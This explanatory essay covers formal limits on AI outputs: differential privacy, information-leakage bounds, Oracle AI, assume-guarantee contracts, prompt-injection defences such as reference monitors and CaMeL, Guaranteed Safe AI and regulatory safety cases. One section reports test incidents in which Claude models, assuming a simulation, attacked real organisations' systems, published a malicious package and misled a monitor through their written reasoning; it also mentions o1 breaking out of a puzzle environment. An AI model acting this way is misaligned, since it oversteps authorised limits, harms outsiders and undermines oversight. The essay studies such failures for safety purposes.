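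The guarantee does depend on the sender's software adding the noise correctly, and rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic can break the guarantee. But the sender can test its own software, while it may never see the recipient's.

### How repeated releases add up

If a data holder makes two releases about the same people, the levels add up. For independent releases, the probabilities of the two outputs multiply, so the factors multiply too, giving $e^{\varepsilon_1} \times e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}$. This table shows the effect of repeated releases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on an event that would have a probability of 0.1% without a certain person's record:

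| Releases | Total $\varepsilon$ | Factor $e^\varepsilon$ | Highest probability with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 | No limit |

Simple addition is pessimistic because it assumes that every release reveals as much as it can. A more careful calculation allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability. If that probability is one in a million, the factor after 100 releases is about 550. This would limit the event's probability to about 55%, which is a weak guarantee but better than no limit.

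The same thing happens when one release covers several people with related secrets. Dwork and Naor note that the guarantee for a group of $n$ people is only a factor of $e^{\varepsilon n}$. For a family of five and a release at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor is 1.65.

Each release's guarantee holds whatever anyone else publishes, but a person's total exposure depends on all the releases that include them. If a hundred hospitals each publish one set of figures about the same patients, no hospital can state the total without knowing what the others have published. So any claim about the total depends on facts the sender doesn't control.

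### The miracle theorem

Differential privacy limits how much one record can influence an output. Researchers in *quantitative information flow* study how much programs reveal about secrets. They have derived a limit on that amount, which depends mainly on how many different outputs a system can emit.

The recipient starts with a probability $\pi(x)$ for each possible secret $x$. The system, called a *channel* in research on quantitative information flow, emits output $o$ with probability $C(x, o)$ when the secret is $x$. The recipient then takes an action $a$ and gains $g(a, x)$. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) gives several examples of the gain function $g$. A thief who gets one attempt at a password gains 1 for the right guess and 0 for any other. With three attempts, the thief gains 1 if the password is among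 the guesses. Other functions give the recipient credit for guessing part of a secret.

Without the output, the best expected gain is

$$V_{\text{before}} = \max_a \sum_x \pi(x)\, g(a, x).$$

With the output, the recipient can choose a different action for each $o$, so the best expected gain is

$$V_{\text{after}} = \sum_o \max_a \sum_x \pi(x)\, C(x, o)\, g(a, x).$$

The *miracle theorem* limits the ratio between the two. As Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, describe it, the limit holds for every set of starting probabilities and every gain function with values between 0 and 1. Only the lower end of that range matters, because multiplying all the gains by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. The limit is

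$$\frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}} \le \sum_o \max_x C(x, o).$$

In a *deterministic* channel, the secret determines the output, so each possible output contributes exactly 1 to the sum and the limit is the number of possible outputs, $k$. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, proves a similar result for systems in which the recipient also chooses inputs. There, $k$ is the largest number of different outputs that any one choice of inputs can produce. If a system picks its outputs partly at random, the limit still can't exceed $k$, because no probability is greater than 1.

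The limit is $k$ for a deterministic channel because a recipient who doesn't have the output can guess it. They can pick one of the $k$ possibilities at random and act as if it were the output, and they will be right with probability $1/k$. If wrong guesses never cause a loss, this recipient expects at least $1/k$ of the gain of someone who has the output. Having the output therefore multiplies the expected gain by at most $k$.

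### From one bit to 500 tokens

A one-bit output has $k = 2$, so it can at most double the chance of guessing a secret. The hint about Ann reaches this limit. Someone who thought she was equally likely to have diabetes or not had a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and became certain after the database answered one yes/no question. The miracle theorem is consistent with Dwork and Naor's theorem, because it limits how much a short output can disclose without ruling out disclosure altogether.

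Twenty bits allow 1,048,576 different outputs. A language model's reply of 500 tokens, the words and word fragments that it writes in, allows $100{,}000^{500} = 10^{2500}$ if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The table shows the best chance that each output could give someone of guessing a four-digit PIN or a random 128-bit encryption key in one attempt:

| Output | Possible outputs | PIN | Encryption key |
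|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in $2^{128}$ |
| One bit | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in $2^{127}$ |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | No limit | 1 in $2^{108}$ |
| 500 tokens | $10^{2500}$ | No limit | No limit |

Twenty bits can reveal an entire PIN but leave the encryption key safe. For a 500-token reply, the theorem gives no useful protection to any secret short enough to fit in the reply, including most passwords, diagnoses and recipes. It still limits the theft of very large secrets, because a reply of this length carries at most about 8,305 bits. Copying a terabyte of unpredictable data would take nearly a billion replies.

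Applying the theorem requires counting everything the recipient can observe. Alvim and colleagues point out that running time and power consumption often depend on secrets. If a system answers only "yes" or "no", but at any of 1,000 moments that the recipient can tell apart, it has 2,000 possible outputs and can reveal almost 11 bits.

### The same factor can be trivial or serious

Alvim and colleagues imagine a file with the passwords of 1,000 users, each ten bits long, and a program that publishes the password of one randomly chosen user. For a recipient who wants to guess the whole file, the chance of success rises from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$, which is still practically zero. For a recipient who wants just one password, no matter whose, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. The chance grows by a factor of 1,024 in both cases, so you learn little from the factor unless you also know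 how well the recipient could have done without the output.

The theorem also requires gains that are never negative, so if an attacker can lose, his gains have to be measured from the worst outcome. Suppose a burglar has narrowed a safe's code down to two possibilities. He gains 1 if he opens the safe and loses 1 if he sets off the alarm, so his expected gain from trying is 0. After learning one bit he is certain to gain 1, and no finite factor turns 0 into 1. If the alarm instead counts as 0 and the open safe as 2, his expected gain goes from 1 to 2, which is the factor that the theorem allows. Alvim and colleagues also study the difference between the expected gains before and after the attacker gets the information, which handles losses more naturally and is closer to the amount of money he would pay for it.

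### Secrets that the program never mentions

An output can also reveal something about a secret that the system has never stored. Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional security and collateral leakage*, illustrate this with two people changing their passwords. Each password is a single letter, A, B or C, with equal probability, and each person uses the same one for Facebook and Twitter. Both must then change their Facebook password. One may choose any letter, including the old one, and the other must choose a different letter. For each person, someone looking over their shoulder sees one letter that is not the new password.

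The observer learns the same amount about both new Facebook passwords, since two possibilities remain for each. But for the person who had to pick a different letter, the probability that the letter the observer saw is the old password, which still works on Twitter, rises from 1/3 to 1/2. For the person who was free to choose any letter, the observer learns nothing about the Twitter password. Bordenabe and colleagues remark that many IT departments impose the stricter rule, although in this example that rule puts the Twitter account at risk.

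The programmer who wrote the password form can't list every secret that might be connected with it, but doesn't need to. Alvim and colleagues prove that the miracle theorem's limit also covers secrets outside the system, however they are connected with the secret inside it. Bordenabe and colleagues extend the result to programs that change the data they work on. Mestel gives the exact worst case as the sum $\sum_o \max_x C(x, o)$ over the outputs that can occur. For the stricter password rule, that sum is $3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$, which is exactly the factor of increase from 1/3 to 1/2.

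Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2020), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, reach the same sum from a different definition. They measure how much an output can improve someone's chance of guessing any function of the secret, including randomised ones. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2024), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, extend this approach to a wider class of gain functions.

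### An output can do harm without revealing anything

Suppose the factory replaces its model with a coin flip, where heads means "clear" and opens the steam valve. The flip reveals nothing about the photographs or anything else, so it satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$ and gives a recipient no advantage in guessing any secret. But it opens the valve on a person in 0.5% of cases, fifty times as often as the model with random errors.

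Differential privacy and the miracle theorem limit how much a recipient can learn from an output beyond what it would otherwise have known, but they don't limit what the recipient then does. The valve opens whenever it receives the word "clear", so it can scald the people near the vent without learning anything about them.

If $g(a, x)$ is the harm that a hostile recipient does, the miracle theorem implies that with $k$ possible outputs, the recipient can do at most $k$ times as much harm as with no output. This bound is useful against someone who already intends to do harm and lacks only a short piece of information, such as a code. It doesn't help with the valve, because a hostile person in control of the valve could leave it open all day, so the baseline is already terrible. In a well-run factory, the harm comes instead from trusting a wrong answer.

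### Oracles with a short list of answers

Some researchers have proposed making a very capable AI safer by allowing it only to answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) call such a system an *Oracle AI*. They were worried about AI that is far more intelligent than people and has flawed goals. After examining various ways to control an Oracle, they concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

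A further restriction is to let the Oracle choose only from a short list of answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) describes two designs meant to prevent an Oracle from using its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control. One of them, the *low-bandwidth Oracle*, is limited in this way and can transmit only a small amount of information. The other, the *counterfactual Oracle*, chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. Because this restricts how the Oracle chooses but not what it can output, the theorems about outputs don't apply to it.

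If a hospital's Oracle can respond only by naming one of 16 approved drugs, each answer carries at most four bits, so a single answer can't contain a computer virus, a recipe for a poison or a persuasive speech. This is true for every recipient, however intelligent the Oracle is, and it is an advantage over a chatbot. But the Oracle could still name a drug that will kill a patient with a rare allergy, and a doctor who trusts it might prescribe that drug. As with the steam vent, the number of possible answers doesn't limit the harm.

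The limit on information also weakens with every question. A 10-kilobyte program has 80,000 bits, so if each drug stood for four bits in an agreed code, a user could extract the program from the hospital's Oracle in 20,000 questions. A script could ask them overnight. To keep the limit meaningful, the developer would have to restrict the total number of answers, including those from other copies of the same Oracle.

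How much information an Oracle can reveal over a series of questions depends greatly on how it handles them. Mestel proved that the information revealed by a deterministic system with a finite number of internal states grows either in proportion to the length of the interaction or with its logarithm. An Oracle that answers "yes" or "no" to 1,000 questions can produce $2^{1000}$ different sequences and reveal 1,000 bits. If it shuts down after its first "yes", only 1,001 sequences are possible, and it can reveal no more than about ten bits. Mestel also found an efficient method for telling which kind of growth a system has.

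Apart from these theorems, a short list also lets the hospital check in advance what would happen if the Oracle gave each of the 16 answers for a particular patient, and remove any drug that would be dangerous. Why the Oracle chose an answer then no longer matters for that patient's safety. Nobody could check $10^{2500}$ possible replies this way. The guarantee depends on the patient's records being correct and on the staff giving the usual dose. If later answers build on earlier ones, the number of cases to check also grows quickly, from 16 for a single question to 1,048,576 for a treatment plan that takes five questions.

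## Guarantees that depend on assumptions about the recipient

The hospital's check of 16 drugs gives a conditional guarantee. Engineers have a standard form for such guarantees, the *assume-guarantee contract*, in which a component guarantees a result $G$ if its environment satisfies an assumption $A$.

For an AI system that can emit the outputs in a set $O$, let $A$ be the set of combinations of consumer and surroundings that the developer allows for. A contract that limits harm to $h$ then promises that

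$$H(o, c, w) \le h \quad\text{for every } o \in O \text{ and every } (c, w) \in A.$$

If $A$ contains every possible combination, the guarantee is unconditional, and the two-output proof shows that $h$ can't be smaller than the worst harm any consumer could do. Removing combinations from $A$ can lower $h$, but the guarantee then covers fewer customers.

### A contract for the deletion command

Suppose a company sells an assistant that tidies customer databases, and buyers try it on a test copy first. For the trial period the company offers this contract:

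| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | No customer loses an account |
| Assumption 1 | The tool that runs the assistant's commands connects only to the test copy |
| Assumption 2 | No other program runs commands from the assistant's log |
| Assumption 3 | Nobody copies the test database over the live one |

While all three assumptions hold, no command the assistant emits, including `delete_user(7731)`, can delete a customer's account, whatever model is inside it. If an engineer then changes one line in the settings so that the tool connects to the live database, the next `delete_user(7731)` deletes an account. The assistant hasn't changed, and every test report about it is still accurate. The seller hasn't broken the contract either, because it guarantees $G$ only when $A$ holds, and $A$ is now false.

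What such a contract is worth therefore depends on how likely the assumptions are to hold. If they fail with probability $\delta$, and harm has a probability of at most $p$ while they hold, then

$$\Pr[\text{harm}] \le (1 - \delta)\,p + \delta \le p + \delta.$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $\delta$ at 1%, the probability of harm could be just over 1%. Improving the assistant would barely lower that probability, but checking the settings daily might.

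Engineers can also join contracts together, so that one component's guarantee is an assumption of the next. For example, a small program could read the settings and block the tool if they refer to a live database. That would guarantee assumption 1 only if the program's list of live databases is up to date, and any such chain eventually reaches an assumption that a person has to check.

### Certifying a car part without a car

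Suppliers of car parts make conditional promises because they often develop a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, allows this for what it calls a *safety element out of context*, which has its own clause in Part 10 (ISO, 2012).

Engineers normally start from the vehicle. They describe a function such as braking, identify its hazards and derive safety requirements for each part. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that a supplier developing a part without a specific vehicle has to assume the results of these early steps. Whoever later builds the part into a vehicle has to show that the assumptions are valid for that vehicle.

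The supplier has to write down many assumptions. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) distinguishes assumptions of use, such as timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, from assumptions of environment, such as electrical characteristics and communication protocols. The supplier then shows that the part meets its safety requirements under those assumptions, and writes a safety manual on how the car maker should integrate, configure and test it. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, defines "safe" software as software that fulfils its safety requirements under the conditions stated in the manual.

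Šljivo and colleagues call a contract *strong* if it applies to every buyer and *weak* if it applies only to some. They demonstrate both kinds on software that moves a lifting arm to a set position, for use in two different construction machines. A strong contract can require any buyer to keep the settings within a certain range. Weak contracts can then state how the software behaves with particular settings, or how accurate it is on a machine with particular physical properties. A language model developer could similarly make one promise to all customers and a further one to those who give the model read-only access.

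The method is harder in practice than it sounds. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on the case, describe a flat motor for electric vehicles. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which is more work than analysing one car. A motor has only a few plausible places in a car, while a general-purpose language model could go into almost any software.

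### The Ariane 5 failure

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight because of software that had worked in Ariane 4. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions explained the failure in *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The software belonged to the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. One step converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven values that might be too large for such a conversion, and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value went over the limit. The calculation was no longer useful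 after lift-off, and continued only because it had been needed on Ariane 4.

In effect, the unit's contract was to supply correct flight data on the assumption that the horizontal value would fit into 16 bits. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody checked this assumption against the planned flight. The assumption was recorded, but the board found that the volume of documentation had effectively hidden it from outside reviewers.

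Two more assumptions about recipients then turned an arithmetic error into a crash. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, because its designers were thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup unit would not share. But the backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit also sent a diagnostic pattern, which an engineer would have recognised as an error report but the flight computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

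### When the recipient can run any program

Suppose a contract identifies the consumer exactly, as a Python interpreter with permission to delete data from the live database. It may still be impossible to tell whether a given output is safe, because the output can be any Python program.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property of what they compute and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. This is known as *Rice's theorem*. A similar argument applies to actions such as deleting an account. If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete account 7731, we could use it to tell whether any program $q$ that has no access to the database finishes. We would write a new program that runs $q$ to the end and then executes `delete_user(7731)`, so that it deletes the account exactly when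 $q$ finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether such programs finish.

The theorem is about machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but one gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ states, which is too many to check in practice.

*The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that universal verification of general-purpose AI safety is impossible, citing Rice's theorem among other results. The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program. But it allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and the database can reject every program that gets this answer. This keeps out all dangerous programs, but also some harmless ones.

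The alternative is to accept a simpler language than Python, so that the checker always finds an answer. The next table shows what this costs:

| What the tool accepts | How to check that account 7731 survives | What users can't do |
|---|---|---|
| One command with a number | Compare the number with 7731 | Handle several accounts in one request |
| A list of such commands | Compare every number with 7731 | Delete all inactive accounts without listing them |
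| "Delete every account that meets this condition", with simple conditions | Look up whether account 7731 meets the condition | Write procedures of their own |
| Any Python program | No general method | No restriction |

In the third row, the checker needs to read both the database and the output. If the condition is "inactive for two years", account 7731 may pass the check on Monday and meet the condition on Tuesday, so the tool should check and delete in one step.

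### Checking each action against granted authority

Checking each of a program's actions just before it takes effect removes the need to predict what the program will do. Li and Zhao propose this for agents. The model proposes an action, and a separate program, called a *reference monitor*, checks it against the authority the user granted and the origin of the instruction. The monitor then permits the action, narrows it or asks a person. If a user asks the agent to close account 7731, the monitor allows `delete_user(7731)` but no other deletion. If the user asks for a summary of some documents, the monitor allows no deletions, even if the documents contain a convincing planted request to delete something.

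Li and Zhao also expect such a monitor to make agents more useful, because developers could stop training them to resist planted instructions. In tests they cite, models with that training failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, before reading any outside material, compared with 3% for the original model.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a working system along these lines. One language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A second model reads emails and documents but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a security policy. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks involving things like email and banking, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantee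 in force, while an undefended system solved 84%. That loss is modest, given that the guarantee doesn't depend on the model spotting an attack.

The main objection is that somebody has to write down the grant. This is easy for closing an account, but it's unclear which actions a user authorises by saying "sort out my inbox". A broad grant lets harmful actions through, while a narrow one blocks useful work or sends the user so many questions that they approve everything without reading. Li and Zhao list this among their open problems, along with how often a monitor may wrongly block an action and how an agent should pass a grant to other agents it starts. A monitor also can't catch the mistake if the user names the wrong customer.

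Li and Zhao reply that these difficulties at least concern the right thing, since a filter that reads only the output lacks the information it needs. That is fair, and a grant can be useful without describing the task in detail. A spending limit like the payment program's £100 works even if nobody has listed what an agent may buy, but only because money is easy to count. No similar number limits the damage from a badly worded email to a customer.

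### Checking outputs against a model of the world

Another way to supply the missing context is to describe the world mathematically and calculate an output's effects. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for systems with three parts. A *world model* predicts the effects of an AI's outputs, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. They write that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, although people usually care about how outputs relate to outcomes.

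Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where the assumptions are only implicit in the training data, to level 5, where a specification has to hold in every possible world, which makes the guarantee unconditional. They think level 5 might suit a system's sensors but not its dealings with society. They suggest accounting for people by listing possible behaviours and proving the specification for each one, instead of predicting what someone will do. For example, a medical chatbot's advice would have to be safe for patients who follow it, ignore it or follow half of it. They acknowledge that "never give harmful advice" would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful can depend on so many facts.

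The world model doesn't have to be perfect. If it is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Guarantees over short periods are therefore much easier to get. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that such guarantees can still be useful if a simpler backup controller is ready to take over. The verifier then only has to show that the AI won't put the system into a state from which the backup can't recover.

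Critics say that this only moves the problem. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather put that effort directly into working out what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson writes that the guarantee for the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars covered the software's design but not the landing itself, and that a defective transistor could still have caused a failure.

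*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes accurate models from exact ones. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without giving the exact temperature, and that may be all a proof needs. A monitor can check for readings that contradict the model and switch the system to a safer mode if it finds any. Every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, but Guaranteed Safe AI makes them explicit.

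The last point is the strongest. But "this value will stay below 32,768" was the kind of cautious, inexact claim that the reply recommends, and it was true of Ariane 4. Writing down an assumption helps only if someone checks whether it holds for the next rocket. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to verify its outputs. This is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every way a disaster could happen, while a plan only has to find one way to succeed.

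The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. The programme was to demonstrate this in at least one physical or operational system, such as an electricity grid or a supply chain.

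The plan has since changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to train specialised ones for the programme. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof, and cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them. In the new plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

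The move to cybersecurity makes the world model problem more manageable, because a program's "world" is mostly other software with written rules. The approach also has a precedent in an earlier US programme, where software with mathematical proofs withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, still hopes to reach power grids and medical devices, but the programme ends in 2027. She expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, people will mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions.

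### Claude models that attacked real systems during tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents that began with a false assumption about where a model's outputs would go. Anthropic was testing how well Claude models could break into computers. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration.

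| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine after its own target became unreachable | As part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | As real, but included in the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | As a simulation |
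| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its target shut down | As a simulation, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

If the assumption had been true, the same outputs would have harmed nobody. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company had found the fourth case, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had attacked what they were told to attack and had arguably been reasonable in believing it was a simulation.

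By September, Anthropic still believed that the incidents would not have happened in properly sealed environments, but it now faulted the models for biased reasoning and recklessness. It had taken what the models wrote about their beliefs too much at face value.

The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of information from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the information to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated that it was dealing with real systems after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as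 before. The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that it was connected to the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

What mattered to Opus 4.7 was permission. It already thought that the company was real, so a record showing that the business had existed for years made hardly any difference:

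| What Anthropic added to the replay | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Record of a years-old business | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

None of the original prompts said which systems the model was allowed to attack, so a reference monitor of the kind Li and Zhao propose would have had no permissions to check the attacks against. Opus 4.7 inferred its own permission, reasoning that anything it could reach from the exercise must be part of it. A list of permitted machines, enforced outside the model, would have kept the attacks from reaching outsiders even with the internet connection open.

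In the Opus 4.6 case, one output led to harm because no system acted on it. When the model found that it had made its target unreachable, it issued a command to abandon the task, but the testing software was misconfigured and didn't carry out the command. The model tried to give up seven more times and looked for other targets between attempts. The internal research model might also have stopped earlier if it had been able to. When Anthropic replayed its run with a working way to give up without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

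These cases suggest adding a clause to the contract about what the component must do when it finds evidence that $A$ is false. Such a clause could apply to a model that reads its surroundings, but not to a parser, which has no information about the database it serves. The Claude models should have stopped. But even an emergency stop is safe only if the systems downstream can cope with it. When Ariane 5's measuring units stopped, the rocket was left without guidance.

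A developer also can't rely on the model to notice when an assumption about the recipient is wrong. The internal research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't have caused the problem.

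A second AI that monitors the first can inherit its mistake about the context, so the monitor needs its own source of information about that context. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

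Anthropic has since tested newer models in a simulated version of these exercises. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had concluded that their surroundings were fake. Their conclusion was correct in this test, so the results can't show how often they would do the same on the real internet.

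## What a developer could demonstrate to a regulator

ControlAI's demand for a safety case before deployment goes back to *A Narrow Path*, its October 2024 plan for preventing superintelligence for at least 20 years. One of the plan's conditions is "no unbounded AIs". Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, defends that condition in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from the same month. He argues that engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will carry before they build it, whereas AI developers may still be discovering what a model can do a year after testing it. He wants developers to be able to state before deployment what a system can and can't do.

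Miotti thinks this is already fairly easy for some systems. One of his examples is a neural network that looks for cancer in medical images. It has trained only on such images and can output only text, so its developer can be confident that it won't hack other computers or improve itself. He also mentions AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which is extremely good at that task but outputs nothing else.

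In both examples he adds a condition about what consumes the output. He isn't giving the cancer network access to anything that can execute code, and he is especially confident about AlphaFold if it has no access to tools that could do something else with its output. The argument needs these conditions. Suppose a hospital connected the cancer network to its booking system, so that the answer "no tumour" cancelled the patient's next scan. The network still couldn't hack anything, but a wrong answer that no doctor had seen could delay treatment.

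Miotti is mainly concerned with capabilities that a government considers dangerous or illegal, such as helping to develop biological weapons, and not with every wrong diagnosis. He believes developers could bound general-purpose models in this sense too. For instance, a developer might show that a model can't discuss chemistry because its training data contained none. But that evidence concerns the model alone. If a customer gives the model a web search tool, it can read about chemistry while working on an answer.

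Another of the plan's conditions forbids AI that can break out of its environment. This protects the assumptions behind the other bounds, because a system that can obtain new tools can change which systems consume its output. Miotti cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 received a broken computer security puzzle. The model gained access to the virtual machine running the puzzle, started a new environment and solved the puzzle there, though it never left the server.

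### Bounds on the joint system

The "Bounded AI" proposal by Mateusz describes an AI that may have large effects, but only within a chosen domain, where those effects must still obey certain constraints. The bounds apply to what Mateusz calls the joint system, which can include several models, the software that turns a model into an agent, filters on its outputs, and the people who supervise it. Agent software can give a model new abilities and monitoring can take some away, so only the abilities of the joint system determine its effects.

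Each system would have a specification with four entries. Two describe how large its effects can be inside and outside its domain, and two describe how reliably people can interrupt those effects. A system counts as bounded if its specification shows that deploying it won't cause unacceptable damage. The less certain the developer is about the size of the effects, the stronger the evidence must be that people can stop them in time.

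Mateusz, like Miotti, uses AlphaFold to show that a bounded system can be very useful. But the proposal suits only domains that the developer understands well enough to know which effects are possible. Mateusz thinks this rules out automating research on AI safety as a whole. Filters and monitors also work only if the model isn't capable enough to get around them, so a regulator would still need evidence about the model, even though the bound applies to the whole system.

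### Four possible demonstrations

Several proposals put the burden of proof on the developer. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that anyone who develops or deploys high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator, and draws on practice in fields such as nuclear safety. But a developer can't measure "the risk" directly. It has to demonstrate something more specific, and there are at least four candidates:

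| What the developer demonstrates | Evidence | Who must control what |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on output form | Tests or a proof of a filter outside the model | Developer runs the model and the filter |
| Limit on information released | Proof about the training method, or a count of possible answers | Developer controls the data and everything released from it |
| Conditional guarantee with named consumers | Tests with those consumers, and regular checks that the assumptions hold | Each consumer's operator keeps its permissions and safeguards in place |
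| Limit on the whole deployed system | Hazard analysis and tests of the model, tools and staff together | One operator controls every step up to the final effect |

A limit on the form of the output is the easiest to demonstrate. A short program can reject everything except the names of the hospital's 16 approved drugs, and an inspector could read that program in an afternoon. Limits on information rest on the theorems about privacy and leakage, so they can hold for every recipient. To bound harm with either kind of limit, the developer also needs facts about the systems that consume the output.

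With a conditional guarantee, the developer names the systems that consume the output and states what they must do, as the supplier of a car part does for car makers. The developer then depends on other companies to keep those assumptions true. It can avoid this dependence by running the consuming systems itself, which turns the guarantee into a limit on the whole deployed system. The guarantee is still conditional, because the assumptions might leave out an earthquake or a dishonest employee. But customers can't break it by changing a setting, because they don't have access to the settings.

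This last demonstration requires the most evidence, and *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how developers could organise it. They would divide the system into parts and argue that each part is safe, then look for ways the parts could interact to cause an unacceptable outcome and argue that these are unlikely. They would chart the argument as linked claims, and could estimate the overall risk by giving each claim a probability and combining them. If safety depends on five claims and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 5%.

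### A protein-design model in all four

Suppose a company has a model that designs enzymes for laundry detergent. A customer describes a stain and a washing temperature, and the model outputs a protein as a string of letters, each representing an amino acid. The string has no physical effect until someone makes the protein, and to do that, customers usually order DNA that encodes it from a synthesis firm. A regulator might worry that somebody will use the model to design a harmful protein.

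The company could show that every output consists of those 20 letters and is at most 300 letters long. This excludes pictures, web addresses and most computer code, although it still allows the string "DELETE". But about $10^{390}$ different 300-letter strings remain possible, and the limit applies equally to useful enzymes and toxins.

Limiting how much information a model reveals could protect secrets in its training data, but it would not limit what a newly designed protein does in someone's body. For example, if the training data included a drug company's unpublished proteins, the detergent company could protect them by training the model with differential privacy or by capping the number of answers, since each 300-letter string carries at most 1,297 bits.

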